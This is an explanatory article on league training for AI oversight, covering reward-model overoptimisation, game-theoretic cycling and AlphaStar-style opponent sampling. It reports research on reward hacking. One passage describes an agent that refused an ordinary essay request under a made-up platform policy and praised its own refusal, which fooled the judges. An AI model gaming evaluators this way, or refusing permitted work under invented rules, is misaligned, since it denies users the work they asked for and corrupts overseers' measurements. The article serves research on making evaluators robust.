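# League training: agents and evaluators that train against each other's blind spots

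## Agents, evaluators and how a fixed evaluator gets exploited

In league training, AI systems train against a population of opponents instead of a single one. The population, or league, contains players that are still learning and frozen copies of earlier players, and each learning player trains against opponents drawn from it. The method became widely known through AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. A 2022 post proposed a league for oversight, in which some players do tasks and others judge or test the work.

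### Training on a learned score

Programs can check sums and run unit tests but can't judge whether a short story is good, so developers train a second model to stand in for human judgement and use its scores for reinforcement learning. The *agent* is the model that does the task (research papers usually call it the policy). It receives a prompt and writes one or more outputs. The *evaluator* is whatever scores or tests the agent's work. It gives each output a number or picks the better of two. Over many rounds, an optimiser adjusts the agent's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring outputs more probable.

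Evaluators come in several forms. A *reward model* is a language model with an added output layer that returns a single number. It is trained on pairs of outputs in which someone has marked the better one, and it learns to give that output a higher number. An *AI judge* is a language model that reads the task and the output and writes a verdict, sometimes after written reasoning. A *critic* describes the faults it finds in a piece of work, for a judge or a person to use.

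Any learned evaluator only approximates what its developers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes this approximation as compression of many qualities into one score, so that very different outputs can get the same score. A flawed evaluator may give full marks to both a valid proof and a fabricated one. A *blind spot* is a class of inputs or behaviours on which a model errs systematically and which its own training does not reveal. *Reward hacking* is exploiting an evaluator's blind spots to raise the score without doing the task better.

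Answer length is a simple example, used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Suppose that longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, which is correct on those data. The optimiser pushes the agent towards longer answers, and for a while they do improve. Once the agent's answers are longer than any in the training data, further length no longer improves them, but the score keeps rising, and nothing in the training data contradicts the link between length and quality. A test on held-out answers from the same source would not have exposed the error either, because it would contain no answers that long. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised agents write very long answers where a short one was preferable.

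### The overoptimisation curve

Measuring the effect required far more quality judgements than Gao and colleagues could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold score. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised agents against the proxies and tracked both scores. As the proxy score rose, the gold score rose at first, peaked, and then fell.

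The curve has a regular shape. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained agent and the model it started from, a measure of how far the agent's distribution over outputs has moved. For reinforcement learning, the gold score relative to the starting model follows

R(d) = d (α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the experiment. The α term gives the early gain and the β term the growing loss. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole gain has gone by the time the agent has moved e times (about 2.7 times) that far. For best-of-*n* sampling, where the agent writes *n* outputs and the proxy picks one, the fitted form is R(d) = d (α − βd). Gao and colleagues chose this second form on data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit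 after the fact.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline came later and from a higher peak. More training comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Many pipelines add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the agent near its starting point. In these experiments the penalty acted like early stopping, leaving the agent at an earlier point on the same curve. Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the agent on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted their results, with quality measured by win rates as judged by GPT-4.

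Gao and colleagues attributed the falling part of the curve mostly to agents drifting away from the outputs the proxy was trained on. They did not expect their experiments to capture agents actively manipulating the evaluator, because their models were too weak to do so. They warned that the curve might not hold for stronger models.

### Reasoning judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of experiment with AI judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose written reasoning is accessible. It scored outputs from 0 to 9, and the team used its scores to fine-tune Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and scores, and then trained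 with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. The team trained agents from three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) against these judges for up to 1,200 steps and tested them on 1,000 held-out prompts.

Agents trained against non-reasoning judges reproduced the 2022 curve. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge while their gold score collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and raised the peak gold score, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it, and neither did penalties on KL divergence.

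Under the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply, but the outputs showed that the agents were exploiting the judge. Asked for an essay on personal habits worth changing, the Llama agent refused. It cited a platform policy whose text it had invented to forbid this very request, then added an assessment declaring its refusal correct. The gold judge gave this answer a 9. The same strategy appeared throughout the more than 100 outputs the researchers inspected by hand. The judge's instructions already included a warning about outputs crafted to win high scores. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this pattern, but this didn't work.

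The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training, which compared each answer with a baseline model's on the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The Llama agent scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. A Llama agent trained under a judge that compares pairs of outputs scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The two Qwen agents did not do as well on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the base models, so a run may not find a trick that transfers this well.

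This had the same effect as the active manipulation that Gao and colleagues had set aside, but the agent did not need a plan to produce it. Trial and error over many steps, with a reward for whatever scored well, is enough to find such a strategy, and an agent with 8 billion parameters found one that worked on much larger judges.

The judges' accuracy on a fixed test did little to predict these problems. The table shows the judges' agreement with the gold judge (Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement) alongside the outcome of training, as Liu and colleagues report them.

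| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | What happened to the agents' gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with scoring rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Never became high; reward hacking as under non-reasoning judges |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | Kept rising, through adversarial outputs |
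| 8B, reasoning, imitation then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | Kept rising, through adversarial outputs |

The agents' gold score collapsed under the judge with the highest agreement but not under the one with the lowest. Learning from the gold judge's reasoning seems to have made the difference. Imitation may have passed on the gold judge's blind spots along with its standards, so that an agent that fooled the small judge also fooled the gold judge. If so, the rising gold score measured how closely the two judges' errors matched, not how good the essays were.

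In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a similar gap between accuracy and usefulness, though their result at first looks opposite. They trained Qwen3 judges to compare short stories, then used the judges' preferences to train story-writing agents. At every size, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold evaluator more often on a fixed test than judges that answered at once, but the judges that answered at once produced better agents in seven of eight matched settings. When judge and agent both had 4 billion parameters, the agent trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 Elo points and had fallen to 501 by step 460, while the agent trained with the judge that answered at once peaked at 961.

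These results conflict with those of Liu and colleagues less than they seem to, because the reasoning judges in the story experiments were trained only by reinforcement learning, which also failed in the earlier study. The gold evaluator here is also a learned model. It was trained on Reddit votes and agrees with 79% of them on held-out pairs. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. I would not conclude from these two studies that reasoning makes an evaluator better or worse. In both, an evaluator's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs was a poor guide to how well it judged once an agent was optimising against it.

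### Three responses

Developers can build a better evaluator and keep it fixed, update the evaluator as the agent changes, or add opponents that keep challenging both the agent and the evaluator.

Wang and colleagues list many ways to build a better fixed evaluator: separate scores for separate qualities, scores for single steps of an answer, explicit rubrics, written critiques. More training data helps as well, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true quality is at most

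σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data, K the KL divergence allowed to the agent, σ the spread of true quality among possible responses, and p the share of those responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason is fairly intuitive. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the data can do no more than point to the best of those, and the best of N random draws from a bell curve improves only with the square root of log N. Taken at face value, doubling the gain means raising M to roughly its fourth power, from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

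Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted this slow growth well, although a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. They picked or reweighted outputs from a fixed model and did not train an agent by reinforcement learning. The proof also assumes that nobody chooses the comparisons based on what is already known about the responses' quality, so it does not cover an evaluator that learns from the agent's latest outputs.

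Gao and colleagues estimated how much such updating could help. Suppose a training run of total distance *d* is split into *k* equal stages, with a fresh reward model trained before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the sum exceeds the single-run score by β d log k. Going from one stage to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. The α term does not change, so errors that come from noise in the reward model remain. The estimate also assumes that each new reward model learns from trustworthy labels. Wang and colleagues warn that without such labels, agent and evaluator can adapt to each other and settle on shared shortcuts while both still appear to score well. They cite an experiment in which a model that generated its own reward signal often failed to become a reliable evaluator without outside human preference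 data.

Another limit of updating the evaluator on the agent's ordinary outputs is that it encounters a blind spot only after the agent has begun to exploit it. Opponents can search for blind spots earlier. Liu and colleagues conclude by calling for developers to keep improving judges through adversarial training and other means. Wang and colleagues describe existing methods in which the agent and reward model play a competitive game, each learning from the other's current behaviour.

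The simplest competitive training is *self-play*, in which a model trains against its own current version. This provides an opponent of matching strength at every stage without human players. An agent and an evaluator that train against each other have different jobs, so this is not strictly self-play, but it is narrow in the same way because each side faces only the other's latest version. A league keeps past players as opponents, so an evaluator that has learned to catch new tricks must also keep catching old ones. A league also adds players with different aims. In self-play, every copy tries to become good at the whole game, but a league can include a player rewarded only for beating one particular opponent, for instance by producing work that a given evaluator scores highly but that trusted answers show to be wrong.

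## Why training against the newest opponent can go in circles

When an agent and an evaluator train only against each other's latest version, every update can beat the current opponent while neither side improves overall. Each side then returns to strategies the other has already beaten. Researchers call this failure *cycling*, and it can appear in a game with only three strategies on each side.

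### The three-shortcut game

Suppose an agent has three shortcuts for reward hacking, A, B and C. The evaluator can check for only one at a time. The agent scores 1 if its shortcut goes undetected and 0 if the evaluator catches it.

| | Evaluator looks for A | Evaluator looks for B | Evaluator looks for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uses A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent uses B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent uses C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

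Whatever the agent gains here, the evaluator loses, which makes this a *zero-sum game*.

Suppose the agent starts with shortcut A while the evaluator looks for shortcut C. The evaluator trains on the agent's outputs and switches to looking for A, so the agent's score drops to 0. The agent moves to B and scores 1 again. The evaluator switches to B, the agent moves to C, and the evaluator switches to C. The agent then returns to A, which the evaluator no longer looks for. After six updates, both sides are back where they started. Every update was a *best response*, a strategy that scores highest against a given opponent, so each side's training worked as intended at every step.

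*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) uses this schedule in its "Arms Race" set-up, where each new wind-farm controller trains only against the latest adversary.

If the evaluator always applies the same rule, an agent that has trained against it scores 1. The evaluator does better by picking one of the three rules at random, with equal probability. Each shortcut then goes undetected two times in three, so the agent averages 2/3 whatever it does. No other mixture of rules does better, because the three probabilities add up to 1. The evaluator must therefore look for at least one shortcut no more than a third of the time, and the agent can use that one. The agent can also guarantee itself 2/3 by choosing its shortcut at random, so the *value* of the game is 2/3.

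The scores recorded during the chase alternate between 0 and 1 and average 1/2, which can look better than 2/3 because it is lower. But if developers freeze the evaluator at any point and keep training the agent, the agent's score goes to 1 and stays there.

### Transitive and cyclic games

In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues work out when self-play avoids such circles. In a symmetric game, both players choose from the same set of strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. They write φ(v, w) for the result when player v meets player w, for example v's probability of winning minus one half. A positive number counts as a win for v, and φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v).

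A game is *transitive* if every result follows from a single rating f:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

Self-play works well in games where a higher rating means a better result against every opponent. A new version that beats the old one must have a higher rating, so it also does better against everyone else. If each version beats the one before it, the latest version beats all the earlier ones.

A game is *cyclic* if every player's results average out to zero over all opponents:

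∫ φ(v, w) dw = 0 for every v.

In some games, any strategy that beats one opponent loses to another. In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock but loses to scissors, and none of the three is better overall. Self-play can move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, with each new strategy beating the last.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game. They rate each player by its average result, f(v) = ∫ φ(v, w) dw. These ratings average zero across all players, because every win is another player's loss. Subtracting the transitive part, f(v) − f(w), from each result therefore leaves a game in which every player averages zero, which makes it cyclic. The averages depend on how much weight each player gets, so the same game splits differently if the set of players changes.

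*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a real example with three Go programs: a version of DeepMind's AlphaGo with a value network, a version with a policy network, and Zen. The table applies the decomposition to their win rates, weighting the three programs equally.

| Match | Win rate of the first program | Result (win rate − ½) | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
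|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | +0.20 | −0.07 | +0.27 |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | +0.50 | +0.23 | +0.27 |
| Zen against value version | 60% | +0.10 | −0.17 | +0.27 |

The cyclic part is exactly rock-paper-scissors. On ratings alone, the policy version should beat the value version and the value version should beat Zen, but the value version beat the policy version and lost to Zen.

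Training can go in circles even when players learn in small steps. In the disc game, an example from the 2019 paper, each player is a point in a disc. A player on the rim beats everyone less than half a turn away on one side and loses to everyone less than half a turn away on the other. A player always improves fastest against a copy of itself by moving at right angles to the line from the centre, so a player that keeps doing this travels around the disc, and smaller steps only slow it down.

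### Treating an agent and an evaluator as one player

The theorem doesn't cover the three-shortcut game directly, because an agent and an evaluator have different jobs and can't swap places. Balduzzi and colleagues explicitly exclude such games. One of their examples is the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake data, such as images, and another tries to tell it from real data. These networks can't swap places either, because putting one network's weights into the other would be meaningless.

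The usual repair is to have each competitor play both roles. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, do this for turn-based games, where moving first may be an advantage, by counting two games as one, with each player going first once. For oversight, a competitor becomes a pair (a, e) of an agent and an evaluator. When two competitors meet, each one's agent faces the other's evaluator. If u(a, e) is the score of agent a under evaluator e, the result is

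φ((a, e), (a′, e′)) = u(a, e′) − u(a′, e).

Swapping the competitors reverses the sign, so the theorem applies. The three-shortcut game has nine such competitors, one for each combination of shortcut and rule. Each competitor's evaluator catches a third of the agents, including its own in a match against itself, and a third of the evaluators catch its agent. Every competitor's average score is therefore zero, and the game is purely cyclic. For example, the competitor that uses A and looks for B beats the one that uses B and looks for C. That one beats the competitor that uses C and looks for A, which in turn beats the first.

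Pairing has a drawback for anyone who mainly cares about the evaluator, because a competitor can rise when its agent gets better at cheating even if its evaluator gets worse. Another approach could be adapted from a method that Balduzzi and colleagues developed in 2018 for agents and the tasks used to test them. The method writes each score as the agent's average skill minus the task's average difficulty, plus a remainder that the averages can't explain. Replacing tasks with evaluators gives separate averages for agents and evaluators. In the three-shortcut table, every row and every column averages 2/3, so the averages rank no shortcut or rule above another, and the remainder accounts for all the variation.

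Neither method makes real oversight a zero-sum game. An agent that does the task properly should get a high score, and an evaluator that rejects everything would be useless even though it would catch every shortcut. The example leaves out honest work, so it also leaves out the need for trusted answers to tell honest work from cheating.

### Forgetting and the lack of a best strategy

Now suppose the evaluator can learn all three rules and apply them together. Its single best strategy is to check for all three shortcuts, which reduces the agent's score to 0. Training against the newest agent may still fail to find this strategy. When the agent moves from A to B, the evaluator's training data no longer contain A, so nothing rewards the evaluator for keeping the rule against A. If learning the rule against B overwrites the rule against A, the cycle continues. If past shortcuts stay in the training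 data, the evaluator keeps the rule against A when it learns the one against B. Once it has also learned the rule against C, none of the three shortcuts works.

Cycling in this version comes from forgetting, whereas in the original version it comes from the game itself, since no single rule beats all three shortcuts. An evaluator that can apply only one rule at a time cannot bring the agent below 2/3, even if it remembers every past shortcut, and it must randomise to reach 2/3. If an evaluator can check for k of n shortcuts at a time, spreading its checks evenly holds the agent to 1 − k/n, so checking for two of the three brings the agent down to 1/3.

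A developer needs to know why training is going in circles, because more memory helps only if the cause is forgetting. An AI judge that can run a separate check for every known trick is limited mainly by compute and forgetting. But if the checks conflict, there may be no single setting that handles every trick. For example, penalising long answers also penalises good answers that need the length.

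Real games can have both a best strategy and enormous cycles. Both players in Go see the whole board, so in principle there is a perfect player that never loses a two-game match in which each side moves first once. Yet Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, each player's early moves encode its identity, a fixed list determines which player should win, and the other loses on purpose. Such players are weak, and no person would play this way, but nothing prevents an optimiser searching among weak strategies from doing so. They also propose that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, with many cycles among middling players and few among the strongest. Data from nine games fit this shape, though none of the games was a contest between an agent and an evaluator.

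Games with hidden information often have no single best strategy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, states that self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games without hidden information, but can oscillate in games such as poker. An agent that must write its answer without knowing which check the evaluator will run is in a situation closer to poker. Even where convergence is provable, a neural network that forgets what it has learned may not meet the conditions of the proof.

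*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) counted cycles among programs that GPT-4.1 mini had evolved for Core War, a game in which programs share one simulated computer and try to crash each other. In each round, the model repeatedly modified programs to find one that beat earlier winners. When the opponents included up to ten past winners instead of only the latest, rock-paper-scissors triplets fell by 77%. This suggests that forgetting caused most of the cycles, though the rest could have either cause.

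The circling was only partial. Even with the latest winner as the sole opponent, later programs beat or tied more of the human-written programs held out of training than earlier ones did. But the search in every round started from all the earlier winners, and a run without that memory might have circled more.

### Measuring progress without a single ranking

The most familiar measure of strength in games is the Elo rating, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings:

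P(v beats w) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(r_v − r_w)/400)).

Suppose a player trains by self-play in a game with three strategies, where the second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, each 64% of the time. A 64% win rate corresponds to about 100 Elo points, so if developers rate each new version only by its matches against the previous one, the rating rises by about 100 points per update. After three updates, the 300-point gain predicts that the newest version will beat the first 85% of the time. But the newest version has returned to the first strategy, so the two are evenly matched.

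Playing all the versions against each other stops the false rise, but Elo still doesn't capture the cycle, because it gives all three strategies the same rating and so predicts a 50% chance of winning for each side in every match. Ratings also depend on who is in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues showed in 2018 that adding copies of a player raises the rating of whoever beats it. A league that stores many near-identical snapshots could inflate ratings this way by accident.

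A poor Elo fit doesn't prove that there is a cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games can be transitive, with stronger players beating weaker ones, without the rating differences adding up as Elo requires. If v beats w 60% of the time, and w beats x 60% of the time, Elo predicts that v will beat x about 69% of the time. If v actually beats x only 61% of the time, Elo's prediction is wrong, but v still ranks above w, and w above x.

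A *payoff table* records how each player in the league fares against every other player, so it shows cycles directly. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) argues for doing the same with language models by scoring each attacker against the whole population of defenders, because testing one set of attacks on one model shows only how that pair fares at that moment.

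Developers can use the table to calculate a *Nash mixture*, a set of probabilities for choosing among the players that no opponent in the table can exploit. In a symmetric game, the mixture at least ties with every player on average. If one player beats all the rest, it gets a probability of 1. In the three-shortcut game, each rule gets a probability of one third. The mixture offers a guarantee against the worst case, but it can be a poor way to exploit a predictable opponent. If an agent always uses A, the mixed evaluator catches it only a third of the time, while an evaluator that always looks for A would catch it every time.

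A player's *exploitability* is how much a best-responding opponent can win against it beyond the value of the game. An evaluator with one fixed rule lets the agent score 1 in a game worth 2/3, so its exploitability is 1/3. The evenly mixed evaluator's exploitability is 0. An agent that always uses the same shortcut can be held to a score of 0, so its exploitability is 2/3. *Reinforcement Learning* averages the two sides' exploitabilities, which gives 1/2 at every step of the chase. The agent's score swings between 0 and 1, but the average exploitability stays flat because neither side is making progress.

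Measuring exploitability requires a best response, which is rarely known. Researchers usually train an opponent to approximate one, and if that opponent is weak, the player looks less exploitable than it is. A good record in self-play doesn't show that a player is hard to exploit either. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) notes that self-play may fail to reach the equilibrium and still produce players that are highly capable against their own training opponents.

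Balduzzi and colleagues define *relative population performance* to compare whole populations. It is the expected result when each population plays the mixture of its members that guarantees it the best result against the other population. If one player beats everyone, the measure compares the best player on each side. Adding players to a population can never lower its performance, so a growing population can't get worse in the way a single player can.

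The same calculation works for a population of evaluators facing agents that use all three shortcuts. If the evaluators have only the rule for A, the agents get 1. If they have the rules for A and B, the agents still get 1 by using C. Adding the rule for C brings the agents down to 2/3. The measure can therefore stay flat while a population gains rules that will matter later.

Balduzzi and colleagues used this measure to compare self-play with three methods that train against mixtures of earlier players. They tested the methods on Colonel Blotto and a continuous relative of it called differentiable Lotto. In Blotto, each player spreads 10 coins over three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there than the opponent. With equal training budgets, self-play did worst in both games when only its final version was counted. When every version it had produced was counted, self-play still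 came last in Lotto, by a smaller margin, but it slightly outperformed two of the three other methods in Blotto. Self-play had apparently found useful strategies in Blotto that its later versions stopped using.

Every calculation from a payoff table is limited to the players in it. Suppose only shortcuts A and B have appeared in a league so far. An evaluator that chooses randomly between those two rules holds the agents in the table to a score of 1/2, and its exploitability within the table is 0. But an agent that discovers C will score 1 against it every time.

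## Keeping earlier versions as opponents and choosing among them

A league needs a rule for choosing among its snapshots (frozen copies of earlier players), because a learner that spends equal time on hundreds of past opponents improves slowly. The oldest such rule, from 1951, gives every past round the same weight.

### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed *fictitious play* as a way to solve two-player games by playing them repeatedly. Each side keeps a record of every strategy its opponent has used. In each round, it assumes the opponent will keep choosing strategies with the same frequencies and plays the best response.

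In the three-shortcut game, the agent therefore uses the shortcut that the evaluator has looked for least often, and the evaluator looks for the shortcut that the agent has used most often. Suppose the agent again starts with A while the evaluator looks for C, and each side keeps its last choice in a tie. The evaluator still goes from A to B to C and back to A, but each cycle takes longer than the last, because as the record grows, it takes more rounds to change which shortcut has the highest or lowest count. The evaluator starts looking for A in round 2, then again in rounds 27 and 92.

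Over the first 100 rounds, the evaluator looks for A 30 times, for B 30 times and for C 40 times. Against an evaluator picked at random from those rounds, an agent could score 0.70 on average by using A or B, only slightly more than the game's value of 2/3. But in round 100, the evaluator looks only for A, so an agent that used B would score 1.

Julia Robinson proved, also in 1951, that this works in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies. The two records, treated as mixtures of strategies, approach equilibrium whatever the starting choices. The guarantee covers only the average over time, so the newest strategy can stay fully exploitable for ever, as it does here. To get the guaranteed evaluator, a developer would have to keep the old versions and pick one at random for each piece of work, or train a single model to imitate the mixture.

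The proof also requires exact best responses and a zero-sum game. Neural networks only approximate best responses, and real oversight is not zero-sum. Fictitious play is therefore a reason to expect less cycling in oversight, but it does not guarantee convergence.

*Fictitious self-play* adapts the idea to players that learn. In the form now common, the system saves a copy of the player after each stage of training and picks the next version's opponents from all the saved copies with equal probability (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*). Version 11, for example, plays each of the ten earlier versions a tenth of the time.

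In evolutionary computing, which improves programs by mutation and selection, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew introduced a similar method in 1997, called the *hall of fame*. It stores the best individual from each generation, and later individuals compete against a sample of these old champions as well as their current rivals. Kumar and colleagues used the same principle in their Core War experiment, where including past winners as opponents reduced the number of cycles.

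### Inside the archive

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes AlphaStar's league, which grew to almost 900 players over 44 days. At regular intervals, the system copied each main player's weights into the league as a new player. The copy's weights stayed fixed while the original kept training.

The league also kept a payoff table, in which a central coordinator estimated how often each learner beat each stored player. The coordinator used these estimates to pick opponents, and separate machines played extra matches to keep them up to date. Win rates can go out of date because the learner keeps changing after the stored player is frozen. If the learner forgets how to beat an old strategy, its win rate in the table falls, and the coordinator can match it against that strategy again so it can relearn.

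An oversight league could use less storage by keeping old agents' outputs instead of the agents themselves. To train an evaluator against an old agent, a developer may need only that agent's outputs and a trusted judgement of each, since the agent finished writing before the evaluator saw anything. Training an agent against an old evaluator requires the evaluator itself, because it has to score new outputs. Stored outputs also cover only the prompts that the old agent received.

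Drawing opponents from the whole archive with equal probability slows learning as the archive grows. With 500 snapshots, a newly discovered trick appears in one match in 500. One remedy is to draw only from recent snapshots. Zhang and colleagues describe a rule in which the learner draws uniformly from the newest fraction 1 − δ of the archive. Setting δ to 0 gives fictitious self-play, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary self-play. With 100 snapshots and δ = 0.8, the learner meets roughly the newest 20 and has no protection against tricks that only older snapshots use.

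Equal probability also makes the result depend on when the system takes snapshots. If training stalls, the archive fills up with near-identical players, which then take up a large share of later matches. A Nash mixture over the payoff table avoids this. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that duplicates do not change the set of results a population can achieve by mixing its members. In rock-paper-scissors with eight copies of scissors, a uniform draw picks scissors 80% of the time, while the Nash mixture gives the eight copies a combined probability of one third.

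### Prioritised fictitious self-play

AlphaStar kept the whole archive but did not draw from it evenly. Vinyals and colleagues point out that uniform sampling wastes many games on opponents that the learner already beats almost every time. Their *prioritised fictitious self-play* picks opponent B for learner A with probability

P(B) = f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C]),

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents C, and f turns a win rate into a weight. The default choice is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours opponents that the learner usually loses to. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, gives the same formula and also leaves the exponent p open. A larger p concentrates the matches on fewer opponents. The alternative is f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about the learner's own strength.

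Suppose the archive holds three players, and the learner beats them 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. The table shows how often the learner would play against each one.

| Learner's win rate | Uniform | f(x) = 1 − x | f(x) = (1 − x)² | f(x) = x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 7% | 1% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 60% | 76% | 21% |

The difference grows when the dangerous opponent is rare. If a learner beats 99 of the 100 players in an archive 99% of the time but beats the last one only 10% of the time, its average win rate is 98%, so a learner that maximises the average gains little by fixing the weakness. The dangerous opponent appears in 1% of matches under uniform sampling, compared with 99% when f(x) = (1 − x)².

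Vinyals and colleagues describe this as moving from the best average result towards the best worst-case result. The worst case often matters most for an evaluator, because training will push an agent towards whichever shortcut still works. An evaluator that catches 99 shortcuts and misses one may have an excellent average and still be useless after the agent is trained further.

An opponent can be too hard to learn much from, because a learner that loses every match gets the same result whatever it tries. The weight x(1 − x), which is the variance of a win-or-lose result with win probability x, is largest at 50%, where the outcome is least predictable. AlphaStar used this weighting for struggling main players and for some of the exploiters described in the next section. In the 100-player example, the learner would face the dangerous opponent in 8% of matches, much more often than under uniform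 sampling but far less often than under the default weighting.

Both weightings fall to zero at a win rate of 100%, so the learner stops meeting opponents that it always beats. This saves time only if the table stays current. Without fresh matches, the learner could forget how to beat such an opponent, but the recorded win rate would stay at 100% and the sampling rule would keep excluding that opponent.

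Unlike a StarCraft match, an oversight match can be scored wrongly, because the evaluator wins when it agrees with a trusted answer, and some trusted answers may be wrong. An old agent whose outputs carry many wrong labels would look like a very strong opponent, and the default weighting would repeatedly train the evaluator on those outputs. The weighting that favours even matches would reduce this, but it would also give the evaluator less practice against real tricks that it nearly always misses.

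### What AlphaStar's sampling rules changed

Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents in a simplified set-up with one map, one of StarCraft's three races and no exploiters. They measured strength as an Elo rating against a fixed set of test players. To measure forgetting, they took the learner's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions and averaged it over training.

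| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions, uniform | 1143 | 69% |
| All past versions, prioritised | 1273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half prioritised | 1540 | 71% |

Self-play produced a strong player, but it forgot some of what it had learned, and at a typical point in training at least one of its earlier versions beat it more often than not. Training against archived versions largely fixed this under all three selection rules, whose results differed by only two percentage points. Prioritising some opponents made the player about 130 Elo points stronger than sampling them uniformly. Playing the latest version again in half the matches added another 267 points.

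Self-play's high Elo rating shows that a test can easily miss forgetting. The test players were 17 trained strategies, such as an early rush, and 40 early, fairly weak players from a full league. None had trained to exploit the learner being rated. A developer who looked only at the Elo ratings might conclude that the archive was worth only 21 points.

In the full league, the main players played 35% of their matches against the latest versions and 50% against prioritised opponents from the whole archive. The remaining 15% were against past exploiters and earlier main players that the current one could no longer beat. If there were no such opponents, those matches went to self-play.

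The full run showed little cycling among the main players. Vinyals and colleagues repeatedly computed the Nash mixture over all players in the league so far, and it put most of its weight on recent ones. One player, created on day 20, entered the mixture immediately and dropped out five days later, when newer players dominated it completely. The league's exploiters may also have reduced cycling, so the result can't be attributed to the archive alone.

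When tasks differ, the environment has to be chosen as well as the opponent. Samvelyan's MAESTRO, tested on a laser-tag game and car racing, chooses the two together, since the hardest opponent on average and the hardest environment on average may not form the hardest pair. For each past opponent, it stores the environments where the learner's *regret* is high. Regret is the gap between the return the best possible policy would get and the learner's return. A hopeless match has low regret because even the best policy would lose it, so using regret avoids one weakness of favoring opponents the learner rarely beats. The best possible policy is unknown, so MAESTRO has to estimate regret.

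An oversight league could apply the same idea to pairs of agents and prompts. For example, an old agent might fool the current evaluator only on medical questions, and its overall win rate would not show this.

### Policy-space response oracles

The methods so far adjust the opponents of a player that trains continuously. A related family of methods adds one new player at a time and uses the payoff table to choose that player's opponents.

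H. Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced the *double oracle* method in 2003. The method starts with a few strategies for each side, fills in their payoff table and computes the equilibrium of this small game. It then uses an oracle, which is any procedure that returns a best response, to search the full game for each side's best response to the other's equilibrium mixture. If a response does better than the strategies already in the table, the method adds it to the table and repeats the process. When neither side can improve, the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game.

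The three-shortcut game takes five rounds. The table follows it from an agent that uses A and an evaluator that looks for C.

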